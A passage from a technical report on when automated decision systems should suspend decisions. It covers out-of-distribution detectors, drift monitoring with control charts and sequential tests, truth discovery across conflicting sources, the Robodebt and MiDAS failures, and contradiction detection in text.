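| NINCO (near) | 61% | 59% | 42% |
| Textures (far) | 61% | 40% | 43% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 49% | 40% | 26% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 37% | 32% | 15% |
| Average | 58% | 52% | 39% |

The method with the best average result still misses most of the hardest near cases. ASH, another detector in the same comparison, had an average AUROC of 0.45, which is worse than guessing. A method known to work well on one network may not work on another.

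Far cases can be much easier for detectors built on CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) compares each image with the names of the familiar classes and with texts about other things. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, its method missed almost none of the handwritten digits (AUROC 1.00) but 37% of the CIFAR-100 images. With ImageNet as the familiar set, it missed 18% of the textures and 61% of the NINCO images, compared with 43% and 42% for the Vendi score.

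CLIP's results need careful reading because its training data came from the internet and probably included many of the objects treated as unfamiliar. Those objects are outside the list of classes but not new to the model. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) avoids this contamination by testing only networks trained on ImageNet.

Benchmarks also make the task easier by letting engineers tune their detectors on samples of unfamiliar images, whereas a lender assessing its first importer has no such sample. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that OpenOOD sets aside 1,763 images for this tuning. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) says that researchers developed most detectors on everyday photographs, and retunes them for each new kind of image.

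When unfamiliar cases are rare, most suspensions are needless, even with a good detector. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar and the detector misses 15% of them, as the Vendi score did on iNaturalist. It catches the other 85. At the usual threshold it also suspends 5% of the 9,900 familiar images, or 495, so only about one in seven suspended images is unfamiliar.

### Predicting failure instead of origin

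The case for using these detectors anyway is that they catch gross errors with little effort. They can have low miss rates on inputs far from the training data, such as a photograph of an apple submitted to a bird classifier or a turnover entered as an income. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a detector placed in front of a model can be added to any system, avoids running the model on rejected cases and makes the reason for each suspension clear. They also note the drawback that such a detector makes no use of the model's own mistakes.

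Guérin and colleagues consider that drawback decisive. They propose judging detectors by the errors they catch, because users want to avoid wrong answers wherever the inputs came from. Using 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two kinds of network, they simulated a perfect detector of origin, which suspended every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. Even when the unfamiliar images all belonged to new classes, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. Under changed conditions it missed more, and it also suspended many right answers.

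In ordinary use the share could be far higher than 7%, because it depends on how common unfamiliar cases are. Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of familiar cases and every case from a new class.

| Unfamiliar cases among 10,000 | Errors on unfamiliar cases | Errors on familiar cases | Errors that a perfect origin detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 95% |
| 100 | 100 | 495 | 17% |

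Jaeger and colleagues compared detectors of both kinds by their error rate among decided cases, averaged over all thresholds. No method beat the highest softmax probability across a realistic range of failures. Distance to the nearest class centre was slightly better on cases far from the training data. When a network that reads house numbers was tested with CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar images, the distance method had an average error rate of 4.9%, against 5.3% for softmax. On ordinary test images from wildlife cameras, the distance method was much worse, at 18.8% against 8.6%.

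Their study covered methods available by 2022, but *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) also found that detectors of unfamiliar inputs are poorly suited to predicting failures, and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites further studies with that result.

Engineers can check a failure-prediction score only against failures they have examples of, and they have none for a new kind of case. A low error rate on last year's applicants, for example, is no evidence of how the system will handle the first importer to apply. NIST's "knowledge limits" principle also rules out answers outside a system's intended domain, even correct ones.

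Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *TrustLoRA*, try to build one system that accepts right answers under changed conditions and rejects both wrong answers and inputs from new classes. They train small add-on modules for different kinds of failure and combine them, so that engineers can adjust how much weight each kind gets.

Keeping two thresholds is simpler. The lender could set a distance detector to suspend only the most extreme 1% of familiar files, which is enough to catch a turnover entered as an income, and leave ordinary errors to the confidence score. With separate thresholds, the lender also knows why a file was suspended, which helps it choose the right reviewer.

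## Monitoring deployed models with control charts (from 2004)

Drift may not be visible in any single file, so a lender has to monitor the whole stream of files, as factory engineers monitor production with control charts. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) applied this idea to learned models in *Learning with Drift Detection*, charting a model's error rate instead of a product's weight.

### Charting the error rate

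Their method needs the right answer after each prediction. It keeps a running error rate, p, and calculates its standard deviation after i cases:

s = √( p(1 − p) / i ).

It also stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, p_min and s_min. There are two limits:

- a *warning* when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min;
- *drift* when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min.

After a warning, the method starts saving new cases. If the error rate falls again, it treats the warning as a false alarm. If the error rate reaches the drift limit, it replaces the model with one trained on the saved cases.

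Suppose the invented lender's model has made 100 errors in 1,000 decisions. Then p is 0.10 and s is 0.0095, so the warning limit is 0.119 and the drift limit is 0.128. If the error rate then doubles to 20%, the warning comes after about 106 more decisions and the drift signal after about 240. The new model would have only about 134 cases to learn from, enough for a simple model at best.

Gama and colleagues tested the method on 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales between 1996 and 1998. The model had to predict whether the price would be above or below its average over the past 24 hours. For the last day in the data, a model trained on all earlier records was wrong 18.7% of the time, and one trained on the last year's records was wrong 12.5% of the time. With the drift detector, the error rate was 10.4%. This matched the lowest error rate found by trying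 134 different starting dates for the training data and using the test answers to pick the best one, which would be impossible in practice because those answers wouldn't be known yet.

The running error rate covers every case since the last reset, so a long stable period slows detection. If the lender's model had made 10,000 decisions before the change instead of 1,000, the drift signal would take about 640 decisions instead of 240.

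In *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) proposed ADWIN, a detector that avoids this problem. It keeps a window of recent cases, splits it into an older and a newer part at many different points, and compares their averages. If two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older one. For example, if 10,000 decisions with a 10% error rate are followed by 300 with a 20% error rate, the overall rate rises only to 10.3%, but the two parts differ by more than four standard errors. The window grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change, so the user doesn't have to guess how fast changes will come. Because testing many splits makes false alarms more likely, ADWIN requires a larger difference than a single comparison would. In return, it has proven bounds on false alarms and missed changes.

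### When the right answers come late

Predictions about an electricity market can be checked within a day, but a lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays. At 400 applications a day, the lender would decide 146,000 applications before it had the first results.

Automation can also remove the source of the answers. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals usually audit X-ray reports by comparing radiologists' readings, which they can't do if no radiologist reads the image. It suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the system calls normal. This works, but at five readings a day, it would take 48 days to collect the 240 cases in the lender example.

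In the meantime, engineers can chart quantities that they can measure without knowing the right answers. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess clinical AI, lists predicted risks, confidence and summary statistics of the inputs. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* adds missing data, the rate of each output, and how often staff override the system. Engineers can also chart the average outlier score to monitor for unfamiliar inputs.

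The suspension rate is the easiest of these to chart because the system already records it. If a lender normally suspends 20% of 400 daily applications, the standard deviation is two percentage points and the three-sigma limits are 14% and 26%. The lower limit matters too, because if many importers entered their turnover as income, the model would process their applications with very high confidence and the suspension rate would fall.

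An average can also hide a change in one group, as *TRIAGE* warns. If the suspension rate rises from 20% to 50% among a tenth of applicants, the overall rate rises only to 23%, well inside the limits. A separate chart for that group, with 40 applications a day, has an upper limit of 39% and would probably signal on the first day.

### Detecting the wrong CT views

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and two universities combined outlier scores with control charts in a February 2024 preprint, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues). The journal version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues), followed in September.

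Their main test used CT scans. Software can display a scan as horizontal slices through the body, called axial views, or as vertical ones. A diagnostic model trained on axial views may do badly on the others, so the monitor had to find vertical slices in a stream of axial ones. It worked in three stages:

1. *Features.* A neural network turns each image into a list of features.
2. *Distance.* The monitor compares this list, A, with the average list for axial images, B. The main measure was cosine similarity, A·B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.
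3. *Chart.* The monitor flags an image if its similarity is more than three standard deviations from the mean for the axial training images.

Zamzmi and colleagues tried features from three networks. One was an autoencoder, which learns without labels by compressing images and rebuilding them. The other two learned from labels that marked each slice as axial or not. One of these was an ordinary classifier, and the other used *contrastive* training, which pulls images of the same kind together and pushes different kinds apart.

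| Features | Wrong views flagged | Axial views passed |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 1.4% | 98.9% |
| Ordinary classifier | 98.5% | 83.0% |
| Contrastive network | 98.0% | 84.8% |

With the same distance and the same chart, the monitor caught either almost none of the wrong views or almost all of them, depending on the features. The autoencoder placed every image at a similar distance from the average, so there was nothing for the chart to detect. Changing the distance to Mahalanobis made little difference. (The journal version's table gives 88.4% for the last figure, but that is the upper end of its own confidence interval, and its text keeps 84.8%.)

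The two successful networks had trained on labelled examples of the fault they had to detect, which a monitor often lacks. A second test, on chest X-rays, was closer to the problem of an unforeseen fault, because the classifier had learned only to tell healthy chests from abnormal ones. It still flagged about 98% of other kinds of image, such as ultrasound and bone X-rays, and only about 1% of chest X-rays. The autoencoder did better than it had on the CT slices, catching just over 90% of the other images, probably because an ultrasound image looks much less like a chest X-ray than a vertical CT slice looks like a horizontal one. Features learned without labels may be good enough to detect images very different from the expected kind, but useless for detecting similar ones.

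### Daily averages and the CUSUM

To test monitoring over time, the FDA researchers simulated 60 days at a clinic with 100 CT images a day. Wrong views made up at most 1% of each day's images for the first 30 days, and 3% to 5% from day 31. The researchers used contrastive features to chart each day's average similarity.

The three-sigma chart signalled on only one day of the second month (day 37 in the preprint and day 34 in the journal version), so a clinic might well have dismissed the signal as a fluke. After a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, this kind of chart signals about once in 30 days. The CUSUM signalled two days after the change and kept moving away from zero.

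The two-day delay depended on an unusually small allowance, k = 0.1. With the more common k = 0.5, the delay was four days. None of the four allowances tested gave a false alarm in the first month, but one simulated month is weak evidence. If k is in standard deviations and the limit is the usual four, a CUSUM with k = 0.1 gives a false alarm about every 20 readings on stable normal data. For a similar change in chest X-rays, the two versions of the paper report delays between zero and two days.

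Zamzmi and colleagues acknowledge that simulated time may not capture how real clinical data change. They also treated each slice as a separate case, although slices from one patient resemble each other.

### Why most flags are false alarms

As with other detectors of unfamiliar images, most flags are false alarms when wrong views are rare. If 1% of 10,000 images are wrong views, the contrastive network flags 98 of the 100 wrong views but also 15.2% of the axial images, so only about 6% of its flags are correct. That percentage rises as wrong views become more common.

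| Wrong views in the stream | Wrong views flagged | Axial views flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,518 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 98 | 1,505 | 6% |
| 4% | 392 | 1,459 | 21% |
| 50% | 4,900 | 760 | 87% |

Detectors tend to look good in tests because test sets often contain about as many wrong images as right ones. When 1% of images are wrong, half the flags can be correct only if the monitor flags no more than about 1% of the axial images. The chest X-ray monitor came close to that rate.

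A three-sigma rule should give a false alarm rate of 0.27% on normally distributed data, far below the 15.2% seen here. That rate also exceeds the one-in-nine maximum that Chebyshev's theorem sets for any distribution, so the new axial images can't have had the same mean and standard deviation as the training images used to set the limits. Networks usually fit their training images more closely than new ones, which would make the limits too narrow. Setting the limits on axial images that the network hadn't trained on would probably prevent many of the false alarms but let more wrong views go undetected.

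Counting flags is also a poor way to monitor the stream. At 100 images a day, a rise in wrong views from 1% to 4% increases the average daily count only from 16 to 18.5 flags, and chance alone moves the count by about 3.7. A three-sigma chart of the count would take about three months to detect the rise. Averaging the similarity scores works better because a very strange image counts for more than one just outside the limit.

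### Harmless and harmful drift

In another test, Zamzmi and colleagues set the chart's limits using chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, then ran the monitor on chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. It flagged 85% of the Spanish images. The study did not measure whether a diagnostic model would have misread those images, so it is unclear whether the flags were useful warnings or false alarms.

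Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should warn only about *harmful* drift, which they define as an increase in the model's error rate beyond a preset tolerance. They trained a network on handwritten digits and then distorted the test images in several ways. Only moving the digits sideways or up and down, which hardly affects a human reader, consistently did serious harm. Drawing zigzags across the digits looked worse but was harmless by their definition. In a test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful.

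The same change in the data can also help one model and harm another. If a model is better at recognising good borrowers than bad ones, its error rate falls when the share of good borrowers rises. A chart of the inputs would signal the change in both cases, whether the model improved or got worse.

### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary test for an increase in a model's error rate, run at the 5% level, has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. An engineer who runs it on fresh data every day will therefore get a false alarm about every 20 days. Rerunning it on all the data so far doesn't solve the problem. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an ordinary confidence bound meant to be wrong 10% of the time soon exceeded that rate when they updated it continuously. Dividing the 10% among all the checks keeps the bound's overall error rate within 10% but makes real changes in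 the model much harder to detect.

*Sequential tests* solve this by using bounds that hold at every moment together. Podkopaev and Ramdas give a warning when

lower bound on the current error rate > upper bound on the original error rate + tolerance.

If the original error rate is at most 12% and the tolerance is five percentage points, the lower bound must exceed 17% before the method gives a warning. Unless harmful drift occurs, the chance of *ever* giving a warning is at most a chosen δ, such as 5%. This guarantee is stronger than a control chart's, since a three-sigma chart will eventually give a false alarm. The method still works when answers arrive late or for only some cases, but it can't give a warning before they arrive.

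An engineer can make any such test more like a control chart by starting a new copy at every case and stopping when any copy gives a warning. The average run length between false alarms is then at least 1/δ cases, or at least 10,000 cases when δ = 0.01%.

*Conformal martingales* are a related method based on betting. For each new case, the monitor calculates a p-value, the share of cases that look at least as strange. While the data are stable, p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that they won't. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply the gambler's money by

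1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, and one of 0.9 by 0.6. On stable data the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a gambler's money ever reaching c times the starting amount is at most 1/c. A monitor that signals at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm.

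If a change makes every new case stranger than half of the old ones, the money grows by about 24% per case and reaches $20 after about 14 cases. But a gambler who always bets on small p-values typically loses about 4% per case while the data are stable, and would have almost nothing left after 1,000 cases. A CUSUM avoids this by resetting at zero. Prinster and colleagues instead spread the money over the three kinds of bet and move it between them.

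The gambler's money is an *e-value*, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. A high e-value is evidence of change, and the engineer can check a running series of e-values at any time without weakening the guarantee.

The standard version signals any change, harmless or not. Prinster and colleagues therefore run two bets side by side. One uses only the inputs, and the other also uses the outcomes. When the first detects a change, the second starts to give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. The researchers illustrate this with simulated patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

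| Change | Bet on inputs only | Reweighted bet | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| More young adults, a familiar group with low risk | Detects a change | Stays low | Adapt without an alarm |
| Patients much older than those in the training data | Detects a change | Signals | Alarm, unfamiliar inputs |
| A new infection that is severe in children | Stays low | Signals | Alarm, same inputs but different outcomes |

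This gives the people who investigate an alarm an idea of where to start.

### Estimating harm without the right answers

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), a J.P. Morgan study, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues tried to detect harmful drift without waiting for outcomes. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors, and use labelled cases to find a cut-off that separates large errors from small ones. In use, they track the share of cases whose predicted error is above the cut-off.

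Suppose the second model correctly flags 6% of the labelled cases as having large errors and wrongly flags another 2%. If it later flags 15% of cases, and wrong flags still make up at most 2% of all cases, then at least 13% now have large errors. The method signals when this estimate exceeds the original 6% by more than chance would explain.

The second model can be quite inaccurate because it only has to rank large errors above small ones. On thousands of artificial changes to four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67%, with 41% false alarms.

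Real changes were harder to detect. For each US state, Amoukou and colleagues trained a model on 2014 census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000, then tested it on other states and years. Their method detected only 48% of the harmful changes, although just 2% of its alarms were false. Its guarantee covers only false alarms and assumes that mistaken flags do not become more common.

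Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, track disagreement between versions of a model instead of predicted errors. Their network learns a range of plausible settings for its last layer. The monitor draws many versions from this range, compares each version's answers with the main model's, and records the highest rate of disagreement. It first does this repeatedly on familiar data, then raises an alarm if the highest rate on a new batch is above, say, 95% of the recorded values. It needs no training data once the model is in use, which helps hospitals that may not keep patient records for this purpose. On hospital data and standard benchmarks, Nguyen and colleagues report few false alarms under harmless drift and detection rates comparable with those of earlier methods.

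No method of this kind can detect a change that affects only the outcomes. If a recession makes the same kinds of applicant default twice as often, the inputs, the model's confidence and the predicted errors don't change. To notice the rise in defaults, a lender needs at least some recent outcomes, such as missed first payments.

### Monitors in hospitals

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* monitored the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals without using labels. The monitor detected shifts linked to patient demographics, hospital type, where patients were admitted from, and important laboratory tests. Updating the model whenever the monitor detected drift significantly improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, reports that the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than that of a model that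 was not updated. This would mean the model without updates scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, so the figure may be a misprint.

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe a team at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, that has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019 and only recently increased its focus on monitoring them. They found few published accounts of practical experience to draw on. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* says that hospitals currently monitor such tools by comparing past outputs with labels that radiologists add by hand. It proposes using a group of models to estimate how much doctors can trust each result as it arrives.

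An alarm also doesn't show what to repair. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that a hospital first look for the cause, with help from the model's developers, clinical staff, IT specialists and statisticians. Automatic updating skips this step and can make the model worse. The pathology review cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues on two easily confused changes, one in the images and one in how common a disease is. Recalibrating for the wrong one can leave the model's probabilities less accurate than before.

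## Contradictory records and documents (from 2007)

Records lack two advantages of paired airspeed probes, which measure the same quantity at the same moment and whose normal error is known to their designers. If a loan applicant's form shows an income of $84,000 and her tax record shows $44,000, the lender can't put three-sigma limits around the difference, because nobody has measured the usual error of either record. The two figures may also describe different things, such as this year's salary and last year's taxable income, in which case both are correct.

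More records don't necessarily help. A credit bureau and a commercial database may both show $84,000 because both took it from an earlier form she filled in. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give two examples of false news that spread across many web sources: a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. A majority vote would have accepted either story.

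Databases usually settle such conflicts by a fixed rule. *Data Fusion*, a tutorial by Dong and Naumann (2009), lists the common ones, such as taking the majority value, the most recent value or the value from one trusted source. The only rule on the list that amounts to a suspension is "Escalate", which exports the conflicting values instead of choosing between them.

### Estimating sources and facts in turn

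*Truth discovery* tries to work out from the conflicting records themselves which sources deserve trust. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, review the many methods. An early one is TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu introduced in 2007. The problem is circular, because a value is credible if reliable sources give it, and a source is reliable if its values are credible. TruthFinder starts with a guess at each source's reliability and then alternates between two calculations:

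credibility of a value = 1 − product of (1 − reliability) over the sources that give it

reliability of a source = average credibility of its values

If the sources are independent, the first formula gives the probability that at least one of them is right. A value reported by two sources, each with a reliability of 0.8, has a credibility of 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. With three such sources, the credibility is 0.992.

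This calculation fails when sources copy from one another. The next table, from the 2009 paper *Integrating Conflicting Data* by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, shows the affiliations that five websites list for five computer scientists. Website A is right about all five. D and E copied from C, and E made a further mistake.

| Scientist | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
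| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA Systems | BEA Systems | BEA Systems |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A plain vote gives the wrong answers for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. If TruthFinder's two formulas start with a reliability of 0.8 for every website, they give these results after one round.

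| Website | Values that are right | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 0.942 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 0.904 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0.994 |
| D | 2 of 5 | 0.994 |
| E | 1 of 5 | 0.955 |

All three websites in the copying group now rank above A and B, the two most accurate. In the next round, the false value for Halevy has a credibility of 0.999998 and the true one 0.994, so the error becomes harder to correct with each round. Both values look nearly certain because the formula doesn't count a vote for Google as a vote against Washington. The published version of TruthFinder scales its scores down to allow for copying, but Dong and colleagues report that it still accepts every value from C.

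### Correcting for copies

Dong and colleagues' correction relies on the difference between shared correct answers and shared mistakes. Two good websites will often agree because there is only one right answer, but they will seldom make the same mistake independently because there are many wrong answers.

Let ε be the chance that a source gets a value wrong on its own, n the number of possible wrong values, and c the share of its values that a copier takes from the other source. Two independent sources give the same wrong value with probability ε²/n. If one copies the other, the probability is cε + (1 − c)ε²/n. With ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, the possible observations have these probabilities.

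| The two sources | If independent | If one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a true value | 0.640 | 0.768 | multiplies them by 1.2 |
| Share a false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | multiplies them by 40 |
| Give different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | divides them by 5 |

Suppose the odds of copying between any two websites start at 1 to 4. C and D share two true values and three false ones, which raises the odds to about 23,000 to 1. A and B share three true values and differ on two, so the chance that one copies the other is about 2%.

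These calculations assume that we already know the true values. Since we don't, the method estimates copying and truth in turn, as TruthFinder does for reliability and truth. When it counts the votes for a value, the first source gets a full vote. Each later source's vote shrinks by a factor of

1 − c × (probability of copying)

for every earlier source that gives the same value. At first, Dong and colleagues' method suspects both groups, with an 87% chance of copying between A and B and 99% among C, D and E. Google gets 1 + 0.30 = 1.30 votes for Halevy. Washington gets 1 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 1.24, so Google wins narrowly. Now that the values A and B share look true, the chance of copying between them falls to 18%, and Google's total rises to 1.85.

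For Carey, discounting isn't enough. BEA Systems still leads with 1.24 votes, against one each for UC Irvine and AT&T. Dong and colleagues therefore also weight each vote by

ln( nA / (1 − A) ),

where A is the source's estimated accuracy. With n = 10, a source that is right 97% of the time gets a weight of 5.8, slightly more than three independent sources that are right 40% of the time. The right answer for Carey takes the lead in the fourth round. By the eleventh, the estimated accuracies of the five websites are 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, close to the true shares.

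A system that can suspend its decision can also use these totals to identify cases that someone should check. The raw votes gave a clear majority of three to two for Halevy and three to one for Carey, but the first discounted totals, 1.30 against 1.24 and 1.24 against 1, show that both cases are close to undecided.

A common mistake can make independent sources look like copiers. If websites that are wrong about a scientist nearly always list the same former employer, two of them will often share that error by chance. In the example above, a shared error would then multiply the odds of copying by about four instead of 40. Dong and colleagues propose an extension that accounts for common errors.

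### Stock prices and flight times on the web

In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015, first published in 2012), Li, Dong and colleagues measured how often such conflicts arise in data that people rely on. They collected 16 facts about each of 1,000 stocks from 55 websites every weekday in July 2011, an hour after the market closed. That December, they collected six facts about each of 1,200 flights a day from 38 websites. They ignored small differences, such as flight times within ten minutes of each other. For a sample of the items, they compared the websites' values with the airlines' own data for flights and with a vote among five leading financial sites for stocks.

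| | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Items with more than one value | 83% | 39% |
| Average number of different values | 3.7 | 1.45 |
| Most common value is right | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Most common value is right, after removing copies | 92.3% | 92.7% |

One website had stopped updating its stock data on 1 June. Excluding that website lowers the share of stock items with conflicting values from 83% to 63%.

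Li and colleagues examined 25 items of each kind by hand to find the causes. Different definitions accounted for 46% of the stock conflicts. For example, a dividend can cover a quarter, a half-year or a year. Out-of-date values accounted for another 34%, and only 11% looked like plain errors. For flights, plain errors made up 56% and definitions another 33%, because some websites counted departure from the gate and others from take-off. Estimating a website's reliability can't settle a conflict over definitions, since each value is correct under its own definition.

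The share of websites that agree on a value works as a confidence score, but the same threshold gives different results for stocks and flights. A system that suspends unless more than half of the websites agree would decide 73% of stock items and get about 2% of those wrong. It would decide 82% of flight items and get 12% of those wrong, because groups of websites copied the same bad data. One group of four websites was only 53% accurate. When between 50% and 60% of websites agreed on a flight value, it was right only half the time. Raising the threshold for flights to 60% would reduce the share of items decided to about 71% and the error rate to about 6%.

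No method was best on both the flight and stock data. TruthFinder did worse than a plain vote on the flights, getting 79.3% right. When Li and colleagues gave it the websites' true accuracies, its score rose to 95.7%, so the problem was how it estimated reliability. The method that discounts copies got 94.3% right on the same day's flight data and averaged 98.7% over the month. On stocks it scored 89.2%, slightly below the plain vote, because it treated numbers very close to the truth as shared mistakes and wrongly detected copying.

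Some errors could not be detected from the data alone. Li and colleagues examined 20 flight errors made by the best method, and in seven of them more than half of the websites gave the wrong value. A system could have corrected those seven only by asking the airline.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared two records of the same person's earnings. People on benefits reported their income to the government each fortnight, while employers reported what they had paid to the tax office, often for a much longer period. Self-Employed Australia, a campaign group, reproduces the procedure from the report of the royal commission that investigated the scheme:

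1. If the two records differed, the recipient had to go online and explain why.
2. If the recipient did not reply, or the reply did not explain the difference, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period.
3. The system compared each fortnight's average with the amount the recipient could earn before losing benefit.

In an invented example, a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The employer correctly reports a total of $26,000, which the system averages to $1,000 a fortnight over the year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150, the system calculates an overpayment of $425 a fortnight, or $5,525 in all, although the student owes nothing.

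Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about this in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. In an article for Austaxpolicy, he points out that averaging is especially likely to be wrong for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The mismatch could still have been a useful trigger for further checks. For someone on benefits all year, the fortnightly reports should add up to the employer's total, so a gap means that at least one record is wrong, but it doesn't show which one or in which fortnight. For someone on benefits for part of the year, even a large gap can arise when both records are correct. In either case, the next step is to look at payslips. Accounting Times' *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* quotes the commission as saying that the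 tax data instead became the "primary source" for debts, "although unconfirmed by the employer or the recipient".

The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. A Senate committee titled its chapter on the scheme "A massive failure of public administration" in *Accountability and justice* (Parliament of Australia, 2022). The royal commissioner's preface, in *Report* (Tasmanian Times, 2023), describes income averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable".

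### MiDAS

In late 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, an automated system that decided who qualified for benefits and whether past recipients had committed fraud. A state department said it was designed to work without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Claimants who later sued said the system flagged discrepancies in their records and could find fraud automatically if they did not answer a questionnaire in time.

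The state's Auditor General found that MiDAS had approved and paid benefits, then reversed its approvals and required repayment with penalties of up to four times the original amount. Judges upheld the agency in only 8% of the misrepresentation cases they heard.

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that figure may exaggerate the error rate among all accusations. But the agency later reviewed more than 62,000 fraud penalties that people had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and refunded $20.8 million (WKAR, *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*, 2017). The fact that someone had not appealed was therefore very poor evidence of fraud.

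Asking people to explain a mismatch is a reasonable fallback, but in both schemes a missing answer could lead to a finding against the person. People may not answer because they have moved, no longer have their payslips or don't understand the question. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that a second audit of MiDAS found the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them. By then, the agency had promised that employees would double-check the system's findings. If no answer arrives by the deadline, the system should send the case to an investigator and keep the accusation on hold.

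### Detecting contradictions in text

The Robodebt records had matching fields to compare, but with ordinary documents a system must first work out whether two passages are about the same fact. Researchers usually treat this as *natural language inference*, in which a model reads a claim and a passage and labels the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither.

Several harmless differences look like contradictions. Here are some invented statements about a loan applicant.

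| First statement | Second statement | Relation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at a hospital | Works as a nurse at St Mary's Hospital | More detail | Keep the second |
| Worked for a bank in 2024 | Works for a school in 2026 | Newer fact | Use the second for current income |
| Earns $84,000 a year | Earns $7,000 a month | Different wording | Convert and compare |
| Jane Smith has no debts | Jane Smith owes $9,000 | Perhaps two people | Check identity first |
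| Earned $84,000 in 2025 | Earned $44,000 in 2025 | Conflict | Suspend or report |

People don't always agree on these relations either. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) sorts sets of retrieved documents into five types: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information and misinformation. Pairs of reviewers who labelled the paper's training examples chose the same type 83% of the time.

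Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, released in June, measure how often a language model's answer ignores a conflict in its sources. Many earlier measures treat all the documents as a single source, so one supporting document can be enough to pass a claim that another document contradicts. ConflictScore works in three steps:

1. Split the answer into single factual claims.
2. Label each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim.
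3. Calculate the share of claims with at least one document on each side, and the average of

contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents).

Suppose an answer makes three claims. Five documents support the first and none contradict it, four support the second and one contradicts it, and two support the third and two contradict it. The documents disagree about two of the three claims, so the first score is 0.67. The second score is the average share of documents that contradict each claim, or (0 + 0.2 + 0.5)/3 = 0.23. A system needs both scores because the first doesn't count a claim as a conflict when every document contradicts it.

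A document counts as support even if it backs only part of a claim, which rewards careful answers. For example, documents that would contradict each other on a blunter claim can all support the claim that "most people should get this vaccine, but some with severe allergies should not."

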